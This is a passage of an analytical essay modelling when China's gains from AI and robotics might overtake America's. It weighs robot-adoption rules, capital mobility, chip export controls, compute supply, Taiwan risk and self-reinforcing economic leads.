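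In the two-country example, if capital grows with output, each year that Chinese firms lag American firms in starting to deploy robots delays the growth breakeven by about 1.3 years. The extra 0.3 years arise because American robots keep multiplying in the meantime. A lag of 18 years, the difference between 2024 and 2042, would put the growth breakeven 26 years after AI's arrival on the rapid path and 33 years after on the gradual path.

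Earlier work gave a fairly similar result, though only for fast automation. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) projected American GDP more than 70 percent above its baseline in 2050, world GDP nearly unchanged, and a breakeven date of 2046 for China. It assumed that capital's share would reach 60 percent in 2060 instead of 2050, which may explain the smaller American gain. *The Future of Global Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2022) assumed slower automation, which had little effect on any region's share of world output. How quickly poorer countries catch up in productivity mattered much more.

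### Comparing the rule with China's behaviour

China already buys more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, which fits poorly with a rule that low-wage countries should wait to adopt them. The pattern extends beyond China. Between 2000 and 2016, robot adoption grew by about 70 percent in North America and Europe and by more than 300 percent elsewhere, according to ITIF's *developing countries are leading global growth in robot adoption* (2022), which summarises research by the economists Efraim Benmelech and Michal Zator. This is only modest evidence, because growth from a small base looks fast in percentage terms and "elsewhere" includes both rich and poor countries.

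Benzell and colleagues could reply that their model is consistent with the robot data. Under business as usual China adopts in 2024, and today's welding arms are that slow kind of automation. The delay until 2042 applies to a method that nobody has yet and that needs far more capital. This is a good reply, but China's robot stock was already growing by about a fifth each year from 2019, so even for ordinary automation the rule seems to date China's adoption several years too late.

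One reason may be that the model has each country switch to robots all at once, whereas Chinese firms switch industry by industry. Electronics, car making, and metal and machinery took 72 percent of the robots installed in China in 2025, according to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Robots can be worthwhile for a car plant in Shanghai but not for a farm in Gansu, and an average Chinese wage does not show that difference.

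Policy is another factor. IFR credits China's success to its national robotics strategy, which the adoption rule leaves out. In the worked example, Chinese firms paying a fifth of American wages would switch to robots only if capital cost them about two-thirds less. A subsidy that large is hard to imagine across a whole economy, but cheaper robots would have the same effect. The model rules this out because it has a single good that people can either consume or invest, so machines never become cheaper relative to everything else. If robots build robots, this is probably the model's most important omission.

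The model already includes rising Chinese wages. Under business as usual, they go from about a fifth of the American level in 2017 to 43 percent in 2050, because China's productivity catches up faster than any other region's. A shortage of workers adds almost nothing to this rise, because when capital can leave, a country with fewer workers uses less of it and wages stay about the same. The two population projections differ by 110 million people in China in 2050, but the Chinese wage differs by only about 5 percent between them.

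Employers seem to respond to shortages more than that. Xinhua reports that the IFR expects worker shortages caused by demographic change to keep driving Chinese demand for robots. If Chinese savings stayed at home, a shrinking workforce would make labour more expensive and capital cheaper, and both would lead firms to adopt robots sooner.

### Savings that may not leave

Under business as usual, Chinese households save so much that in 2050 they own $518 trillion in assets, while firms in China use only $308 trillion of capital. American residents own $100 trillion, and firms in the United States use $220 trillion. Foreign investment accounts for most of the difference, which is why China does somewhat better on national income than on GDP.

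If those savings stayed at home, China would have $518 trillion of capital instead of $308 trillion. With a capital share of about 0.41, its output in 2050 would be roughly 23 percent higher. The United States, with only its own $100 trillion, would produce about 25 percent less. These figures are upper limits, because some of the assets are government debt, and because people would save less in China and more in the United States as returns diverged.

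Even before AI, far more Chinese money flows abroad in the model than recent experience suggests. The simulated gap between Chinese assets and Chinese capital in 2050 is more than three times China's GDP that year. A current-account surplus held at 4 percent of GDP, the IMF's forecast for 2026, would add up to about one year's GDP by then.

Both governments also restrict capital flows. China limits how much money its households and firms can move abroad, and the United States restricts American investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. Some Chinese savings still go abroad despite China's limits, because its trade surplus becomes foreign assets held by exporters, banks or the state. But the limits can keep the return on capital in China below the return elsewhere.

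*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026) models barriers to cross-border investment as a cost of holding foreign assets that rises with the political distance between two countries. In the model, firms produce with ordinary capital, labour and AI capital that they buy across borders. Losses from the barriers grow faster than political distance, and the country behind in AI loses more because it needs foreign money and technology to catch up. Countries that trade with both blocs can gain by passing investment between them, as long as the split is not complete.

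The finding about the lagging country only partly fits China. China has savings to spare and needs foreign chips more than foreign money, so barriers to finance and to technology would affect it differently. A barrier to finance alone could even help Chinese growth, though Chinese savers would earn less.

In the two-country example, a difference in the cost of capital matters more than a rise that both countries share:

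| Yearly rise in the cost of capital | Growth breakeven, rapid path | Growth breakeven, gradual path |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent in the US, 3 percent in China | 1.8 years | 7.1 years |
| 5 percent in both | 2.75 years | 11.0 years |
| 3 percent in the US, 5 percent in China | 3.5 years | 14.2 years |

In the top row, capital controls keep Chinese savings at home. The bottom row could apply if investors came to see China as riskier and the rest of the world's savings went to the United States. The top row seems more likely, since China does not depend on foreign savings.

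### Mobility or the adoption rule

In the simulation by Benzell and colleagues, free movement of capital and the adoption rule hurt China in different ways. If Chinese firms kept the old method and the world return on capital rose from 2.8 to 7.4 percent, they would use so much less capital that output in 2050 would be about a quarter lower, assuming 5 percent depreciation and ignoring taxes. The simulated loss is 17 percent, so capital mobility can account for all of it. The adoption rule is why China has no offsetting gain until 2042.

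Experiments with the parent model in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) help to separate the two. When only the United States could automate, at the historical pace, American GDP in 2050 was 8.3 percent higher than in a world without automation. When every region could choose to automate, the American gain fell to 5.1 percent because the other adopters competed for capital. At ten times the historical pace, the American gain was 115 percent, the world return reached 8.7 percent, and several regions delayed adoption, including Britain, which waited until 2032 but otherwise switched at once.

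Forcing regions to adopt when the rule was to wait raised output only in India, by up to 1.5 percent, and Indian firms would have gone back to the old method as soon as they could. So waiting is usually the right choice at the prices these countries face. Ordering Chinese firms to automate would not, on this evidence, bring the American gain to China, though cheaper capital might. In the unit-cost example, if capital controls kept China's cost of capital 30 percent below the original American level, Chinese firms would automate when their wages reached 41 percent of American wages. That would take about 15 years, half as long as when the American boom raises the cost of capital for everyone.

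The adoption rule is the main cause of the long American lead, and capital mobility determines how long the rule binds. In the two-country example, free movement of capital barely changes the breakeven date without the rule. If capital could not move freely, China's own savings would shorten the wait.

Benzell and colleagues also reply that China's gain stays smaller long after it adopts. By 2100 both countries have used a method with a capital share of about 60 percent for decades, and the American gain is still nearly three times China's. They attribute this to higher American productivity and lower corporate taxes, which make each unit of capital worth more in the United States. In their model, China reaches about 76 percent of American productivity by 2100. They chose that input before adding AI, and other inputs are defensible. In the 2022 model, which had slow automation, China's share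 of world output in 2100 was 27.0 percent in the baseline and 22.2 percent if recent catch-up continued everywhere. With a statistical forecast in which Chinese catch-up almost stops, China and India together produced 15.8 percent.

For the two-country model, the reasonable central setting has capital growing with output and its cost rising by about 5 percent a year in both countries. The wait before Chinese firms deploy robots has to be set separately. A wait of eighteen years is hard to reconcile with Chinese factories' current robot purchases and the falling price of Chinese machines, while assuming no wait ignores the wage gap. A wait of up to five years puts the growth breakeven between about 3 and 9 years after AI's arrival under rapid deployment, and between 11 and 17 years under gradual deployment.

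## Setting the date AI arrives and who has the computing power

The two-country example has so far counted years from the arrival of transformative AI, but the calendar year of arrival also matters. The American advantage in cognitive work, 2.5 points of growth a year in the example, depends partly on a lead in computing power. If China gains on the United States in chips and electricity, that advantage will be smaller the later AI arrives, and Chinese robots will have a smaller gap to close.

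### The argument that delay favours China

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, set out this argument in *Why America Wins* in 2025. The group estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent, and expected these shares to hold through 2027. Chinese firms paid about 60 percent more for compute because of American export controls, and they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American firms.

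More researchers would not make up for China's shortage of chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in research talent speeds up AI progress only 25-fold. Pooling compute would help more. If China put most of its chips into a single national project, that project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company.

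How soon China achieves chip independence depends largely on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The group thought China might make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States kept enforcing its controls poorly. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. The group expected AI to start rapidly improving itself in 2027 or 2028, before either date, but conceded that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s instead.

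### Chips at the end of 2026

The American lead in compute has grown since then. Shares of 75 and 15 percent implied a fivefold lead, but the United States now has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Part of the increase may come from a change of measure. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey on an investment blog, attributes the 16-fold figure to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it as a lead in training compute only.

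Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The Institute for Progress puts China's total at 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million in 2026.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 880,000, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. It makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about a seventh as much computation. Its main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before American controls took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

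Epoch AI also considers an optimistic case in which Chinese production of this memory grows 18-fold by the end of 2030. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But Nvidia's output is on course to quadruple between 2026 and 2028. If it quadrupled again by 2030, Huawei's output would be 3 to 4 percent of Nvidia's, about the same as now.

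The forecast of chip independence in the early 2030s therefore looks early, at least if independence means matching American supply. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive after 2030. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025), a scenario published on LessWrong, has China mass-producing chips with its own EUV machines in 2031. China then passes Western output in early 2034, because it doubles production every year while Western production grows 1.6-fold a year. The author now gives only about a 30 percent chance to lithography progress that fast.

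Data centres show the same shortage. Epoch AI used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. The site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents now and projects 141,000 in early 2028. One site is weak evidence about the whole country, especially since Chinese companies rent larger clusters abroad, but it is better evidence about what holds China back, because Horinger has spare power and Huawei has too few chips.

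### Export controls and rented chips

Much of China's compute comes from American-designed chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Chinese firms also rent American chips abroad, mainly in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train leading models.

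In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that existing limits on chip shipments would extend to renting chips remotely through third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more compute than about 760 H100s provide. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026) and tightens the checks on foundries that make chips for other firms.

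ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would put China's supply of compute for training leading models a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Blocking about half would therefore put it around six months behind. The rule may block less than half, because it exempts systems that only recommend content and does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it fully.

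Direct sales could matter more than renting. Since January, Washington has considered applications to sell China the H200, the successor to the H100, under security conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Any forecast of the American lead in compute therefore depends partly on American export policy, which has both loosened and tightened within a single year.

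### Electricity

China's advantage in electricity has not yet given it much of an advantage in computing power. China has about 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, and companies are building or have announced another 50, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026). Data centres take 12 to 18 months to build in China and 18 to 24 in the United States. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

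Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that cheap energy lets China make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China does not have enough chips to do this. Huang cited China's large share of the world's mainstream chips, but most of those run things like cars and washing machines. Heffernan, who believes energy will decide the contest, estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity.

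Even with enough chips, China would need much more power than the United States for the same amount of computing, because Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as China's own, according to Xataka. If China filled all 74 gigawatts with its own chips, it would have about half the compute that the United States could get from 56 gigawatts of the newest Nvidia chips. Electricity should therefore start to favour China only after its chip supply improves, so it is a reason to expect a smaller American edge in the 2030s rather than in 2028.

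### Training models and running AI workers

Compute is used to train AI models and then to run them, a step called inference. In the two-country example, training compute affects when transformative AI arrives in each country, and inference compute affects how fast each country's cognitive work grows afterwards.

The United States' lead in training compute has given it a surprisingly short lead in models. China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold lead in training compute should be worth about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese developers make up roughly half of that through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If the gap stays this short, China gets transformative AI about half a year after the United States.

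Running models takes more compute than training them, and it will take even more if AI does much of an economy's work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China needs about 431,000 H100-equivalents to run its models and recommendation systems, and about 128,000 for training. Distillation does little to help with running models, because a copied model still needs chips to run.

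Huawei's chips are better suited to generating text than to training. The speed of text generation depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and by that measure Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, failed to complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Chinese developers now use more domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them. Training on Chinese chips may be improving. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

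The example's growth rates for cognitive work, 10 percent a year in the United States and 8 percent in China, can be roughly checked against the number of AI agents each country's chips can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they use leading models. Suppose the United States runs 75 percent of them and China 5 percent, and each agent works around the clock, or about four times the hours of a full-time employee. The American agents would then work as many hours as 100 to 500 million full-time employees, compared with about 106 million cognitive workers in the country. The Chinese agents would work as many hours as 7 to 36 million, compared with perhaps 385 million cognitive workers.

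If compute sets the limit, 8 percent annual growth in cognitive work is far too high for China. At only 2 percent, the American edge would be 4 points instead of 2.5. But Epoch AI also estimates that the same memory could run billions of agents with efficient open models, which are a Chinese speciality. In that case, both countries could run more agents than their firms know how to use, and the edge would depend on how fast firms adopt AI. The example's small gap between 10 and 8 percent fits this second case.

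### The arrival breakeven over five years

To calculate the arrival breakeven for a five-year window, suppose the American edge is 2.5 percentage points a year (0.025) if AI arrives in 2027, and 0.25 points (0.0025) smaller for each year it arrives later. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose also that the edge stays at its arrival value for all five years, capital stays on its no-AI path, and robots start from zero whenever AI arrives.

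If AI arrives in 2027, the United States' edge of 2.5 points a year adds up to 12.5 points over five years. China's advantage from robots starts at zero. On the rapid path it grows by 0.9 points each year and adds up to 11.25 points over the same period (½ × 0.9 × 5²). On the gradual path it grows by 0.225 points each year and adds up to 2.8 points.

| Year AI arrives | American edge (points a year) | Larger five-year gain, rapid path | Larger five-year gain, gradual path |
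|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 | US by 1.25 points | US by 9.7 points |
| 2028 | 2.25 | Equal | US by 8.4 points |
| 2030 | 1.75 | China by 2.5 points | US by 5.9 points |
| 2034 | 0.75 | China by 7.5 points | US by 0.9 points |
| 2035 | 0.5 | China by 8.75 points | China by 0.3 points |

China gains more than the United States if AI arrives after 2028 on the rapid path, or after late 2034 on the gradual one. Robots matter much less on the gradual path because few of them are at work before the five-year window ends. With a ten-year window, the gradual path's date is mid-2032 instead. Letting capital grow with output while its cost rises by 5 percent a year changes the five-year dates by about a month.

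The rapid path's date is more believable than the gradual path's. In the example, better access to chips can remove only part of the American edge, because cognitive work is a larger share of the American economy. If Chinese cognitive work grew as fast as American, at 10 percent a year, AI would add 4.5 points to American growth and 2.5 to Chinese growth, leaving an edge of 2 points. The rapid path's date requires an edge of 2.25 points, which China reaches if its cognitive work grows by 9 percent a year. The gradual path's date requires an edge of about 0.56 points, so Chinese cognitive work would have to grow by nearly 16 percent a year while American cognitive work grew by 10. Better access to chips would not by itself explain that. If the edge stops falling at 2 points, the gradual path has no arrival breakeven within a five-year window.

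Stricter export controls could slow or postpone the decline of the edge. In the third row below, the edge stays at 2.5 points until 2032, which matches the roughly five-year delay the AI Futures Project expected from strict enforcement. The last two rows show a six-month lag in Chinese AI, which also delays Chinese robots, and a larger edge caused by a Chinese compute shortage.

| Assumption | Arrival breakeven, rapid path | Arrival breakeven, gradual path |
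|---|---|---|
| Edge falls by 0.25 points a year from 2027 | 2028 | late 2034 |
| Edge falls half as fast | 2029 | mid-2042 |
| Edge stays at 2.5 points until 2032, then falls by 0.25 a year | 2033 | late 2039 |
| First row, but AI reaches China six months later | mid-2031 | early 2037 |
| Edge starts at 4 points, then falls by 0.25 a year | 2034 | late 2040 |

On the rapid path, strict controls move the breakeven date by five years but barely change the gains. If the US edge in cognitive work stays at 2.5 points, the United States leads by 1.25 points after five years, when gains are about 26 percent. A small error in the estimated speed of robot deployment would reverse that lead. Controls matter more on the gradual path, where the result depends almost entirely on the edge in cognitive work.

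The rule on rented compute is a smaller change. If it delayed the whole decline of the edge by six months, the dates would move to mid-2028 and spring 2035.

### Taiwan and chip supply shocks

Both countries' chip supplies depend on Taiwan, which makes more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chips. Even chips made in the United States go there for packaging, the final stage of production, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. A war or blockade could therefore suddenly change the American advantage in computing power.

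Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A confidential 2022 industry study found a smaller difference, estimating that losing Taiwan's chips would cut output by 16 percent in China and 11 percent in the United States, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026).

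Neither figure translates directly into a breakeven date, because both measure the loss to the whole economy, including factories that would have needed chips without any AI. The gain from AI is how far the economy rises above the path it would have followed without AI, and a shock of this kind would lower that path too. A blockade could hurt China's economy more than America's and still shrink the American lead in AI, because American AI companies rely on Taiwan for new chips while Huawei increasingly uses a Chinese foundry. In romeo's scenario, a Chinese blockade in late 2034 cuts the flow of new AI chips to the United States by 40 percent, even though much of the production has already moved there. Chips already in data centres would keep working, so the United States would keep its existing lead for a while.

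China also has a narrower form of leverage. It supplies more than 5 percent of the equipment and materials American chipmakers use and has about 90 percent of the rare earths chip production requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

### If the compute gap widens

Most of the late-2026 evidence on chips suggests that delay favours the United States, at least until 2030, whereas the illustration assumes that it favours China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in performance per chip to grow from about 7-fold to about 17.5-fold in 2027. It also reports that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continued, Horinger would fall from 7 percent of the largest site's capacity to under 3 percent by early 2028, even after its planned expansion.

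American firms also have more money to spend on chips. Goldman Sachs expects the largest American technology companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts about $102 billion, according to Heffernan. China's six leading AI companies together bring in about a tenth as much revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

Some evidence suggests a stable gap instead. Heffernan reports that Chinese investment is growing by more than 80 percent a year, slightly faster than American investment, and the Institute for Progress expects China's compute to nearly double in 2027. But the market research firm IDC expects slower growth over the longer run, with China's AI computing power growing by about 50 percent a year between 2025 and 2030, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Nvidia's yearly output,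 by comparison, is roughly doubling.

If the American edge in growth rose by 0.25 points for each year of delay, there would be no arrival breakeven within five years on either path, and waiting would favour the United States. If AI arrived in 2031, the edge would be 3.5 points, and the growth breakeven on the rapid path would come after 3.9 years instead of 2.8. However, a wider compute gap might not increase the edge, because extra chips add little to output if American firms already have more AI workers than they can use.

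On this evidence, assuming that the American edge starts shrinking in 2027 is too favourable to China. Holding the edge at 2.5 points until about 2032 and then letting it fall to 2 fits the chip forecasts better. With that change, the breakeven date for AI's arrival is 2033 on the rapid path, while on the gradual path China never gains more than the United States within five years.

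## Judging whether an early gain lasts

In the two-country example, the American lead after three years adds nothing to American growth in the fourth, so China only has to grow faster for long enough to catch up. In reality, a lead might help the leader grow faster, and then a breakeven that would have come late may never come. The follower might also be able to copy what the leader has built, which would bring the breakeven sooner.

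### How a lead can feed itself

The RAND model that Sytsma published in February 2026 addresses this question most directly. A decisive economic advantage, in Sytsma's terms, is a lead in AI that reinforces itself until nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance. The model has a leader and a follower, which can be single countries or groups of countries, and it tracks the gaps between them:

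| Gap | What it measures | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | How good each side's AI is | Experience from using AI widely, and possibly AI that speeds up AI research | Copying by the follower |
| Deployment | How much work AI does in each economy | Better AI, which more firms want to use | Saturation in the leading economy, adoption in the other, and shortages of hardware |
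| Hardware | Chips, data centres and power | Investment from the leader's higher income | The follower's own construction |
| Capital (if it adjusts slowly) | Other equipment and buildings | Investment from the leader's higher income | Wear |

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so the gaps can be added together. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as productive as the follower's and AI has doubled the leader's effective workforce relative to the follower's. The leader's income per person is then about 2.6 times the follower's at first, and four times once its other equipment has grown to match its larger effective workforce.

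When hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether a lead lasts:

yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − c × technology gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − s × deployment gap

Here β is how much the leader learns from using AI widely, and ρ is how much having better AI speeds up deployment. The rates c and s are how fast each gap would close without these effects. Both gaps close if c × s is larger than β × ρ. If it is smaller, any initial lead grows, however small.

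For example, suppose the follower would halve the technology gap in five years (c = 0.14) and the deployment gap in four (s = 0.17). If β and ρ are equal, the threshold is about 0.15. At 0.1, the lead eventually halves about every 13 years. At 0.2, it doubles about every 15 years, and at 0.5, the middle of the range that Sytsma tries, it doubles every two. (Doubling a logarithmic lead turns a 20 percent advantage into 44 percent.)

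If better AI speeds up the leader's research by more than the follower can copy, c becomes negative and the lead always grows. This is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself.

A hardware shortage slows the leader, which cannot run more AI than its chips allow, but the leader also has more income to spend on chips. If the hardware gap would close at rate h and responds to the income gap at rate μ, the lead grows when β × μ is larger than c × (h − μ). Sytsma matches the range for μ, 0.003 to 0.1, to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. With c at 0.14 and h at 0.2, β must exceed about 0.79 for the lead to grow if μ is 0.03, but only 0.14 if μ is 0.1. With very heavy investment, a chip shortage can therefore protect the leader.

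### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for the feedbacks and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The gaps closed in about 20 percent of the runs. In 39 to 62 percent of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

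These percentages depend on the range of values chosen for the technology feedback, so they are not estimates of how likely a permanent lead is. The simulation draws the feedback evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values make the lead reinforce itself. Roughly 78 percent of the runs with such a value reached a 100-fold gap, making up 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that did. Slightly more than half of the other 1,500 or so runs converged, and only about 5 percent reached a 100-fold gap. Reinvestment in hardware produced nearly all of those gaps, and learning through deployment alone produced just two.

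There is little evidence for the top of the range. Sytsma starts from AI software that becomes twice as efficient every six months, and assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of the progress matters for the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others copy it. This gives a feedback of about 0.5 a year. Nobody has measured the fraction the leader keeps, but even a twentieth would give a positive feedback of about 0.1.

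Two simplifications also make the model produce permanent leads too easily. AI can replace any worker, even a bricklayer, so a shortage of physical labour never limits a software lead. And copying gets no easier as the follower falls further behind, although there is more to copy. If it did get easier, Sytsma notes, a runaway lead would settle at a large but finite size.

How well a follower can limit a lead depends on its source. In one test, the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, then tries to restrict the leader's chips, infrastructure and learning. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases where the lead came from reinvestment or learning, but in only 12 percent of cases where AI was improving itself. Earlier action generally worked better than stronger but later action.

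The leader in this model need not be the United States. Sytsma points out that China could gain an advantage without having the best AI models, because it can deploy and build on a large scale. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, China's chance of overtaking the United States likewise comes from increasing the number and capability of its AI agents once they produce on their own.

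### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that one country might outgrow the rest of the world through economic growth alone. In recent history, rich countries have grown at roughly constant percentage rates, and the ratio between two economies stays fixed when they grow at the same rate. Once AI and robots can do people's work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise as its economy gets larger.

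For example, suppose yearly growth equals 10 percent times output, and two economies start at sizes 1.5 and 1:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 15 percent | 1 | 10 percent | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 21 percent | 1.25 | 12.5 percent | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 37.5 percent | 1.7 | 17 percent | 2.25 |
| 6 | 15 | 150 percent | 2.5 | 25 percent | 6 |

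The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, 3.3 years later. That delay stays constant, but the ratio of their outputs rises because the larger economy grows by a larger percentage in each successive 3.3-year period. The formula gives infinite output for the larger economy before the end of year seven, so it can only describe the period before land, energy or something else runs short.

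The starting sizes are almost exactly those of the United States and China at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, China starts 37 percent larger, and the same formula makes it three times the size of the United States after six years. Neither measure is ideal, because the argument favours the country that can turn more of its output into additional AI and machines, which may not be the one with the larger GDP.

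*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines the condition for growth to accelerate in this way. Growth slows as new ideas get harder to find, but automated research counters this because progress in one field helps others and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. This suggests that acceleration needs less automation than one might expect, though the result depends on how strong those two effects are.

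Countries that trade extensively grow together, so Davidson thinks the relevant unit is a trading bloc, which would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would take the American share above 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Such a bloc could stop trading with everyone else, or trade only on terms that preserved its lead. If it stopped trading, it would lose some output while it learned to make what it had imported, but growth might soon make up the loss.

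Davidson's main reservation is technology diffusion. The leader has to invent things, while others can buy, study and copy them. American AI companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI that does cognitive work is most valuable where it has workers and factories to direct, and most of these are outside the United States. He expects American AI to help build new robots in countries such as Germany, and the same reasoning applies to China if its firms can get access to that AI. He thinks the leader could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent diffusion, most plausibly by an American-led bloc that extended today's export controls on chips. That would cost American firms sales in the years when the United States was ahead.

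### Robots that build robots

When robots build more robots, a simple formula gives the speed at which physical output grows:

yearly growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of machinery − wear

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) breaks down the 18 percent yearly growth that Korinek and Suh calculate for a fully automated economy. A dollar of machinery produces half a dollar of output a year, and the economy reinvests 56 percent of its output, which adds 28 percent to the machinery each year. Since 10 percent of the machinery also wears out each year, net growth is 18 percent, and output doubles in just under four years.

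Binder's much faster estimate in AI Frontiers, a doubling about once a year, comes from tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others. He calculates how fast the whole system could expand if robots did all the work and all spare output went into expansion. Today's economy cannot do this because new factories would lack workers.

The doubling time determines the value of a head start. If two countries grow at the same rate and one starts two years earlier, its advantage in physical output is:

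| Assumption | Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, all spare output reinvested | 1 year | 4 times |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months | 2.3 times |
| Binder, no fossil fuels | nearly 2 years | about 2 times |
| Korinek and Suh's automated economy | 3.9 years | 1.4 times |

No economy could reach these speeds immediately. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts that gives the technical details, energy is the slowest of the essential sectors. American energy production takes about four years to double the first time and about two years the second time. The first doubling is slow because the United States makes few machines and little metal compared with what rapid growth needs. If factories run around the clock, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. That is nearly twice what the rapid path implies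 for the United States by then, if each robot does one person's work.

China would probably lose less time in this stage. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds similar maximum growth rates for other advanced economies, so production methods alone give neither country much advantage. But China has a larger share of its economy in industry and construction, more room to expand its power supply, and a higher savings rate. With round-the-clock factories and a half-year construction delay, raising the savings rate from 30 to 50 percent cuts the time to the first doubling of energy production from 5.3 years to 4.3.

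Such a head start would also benefit China more. In the two-country formula, quadrupling physical work raises Chinese GDP by 52 percent and American GDP by 23 percent, because physical work has twice the share in China. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance first.

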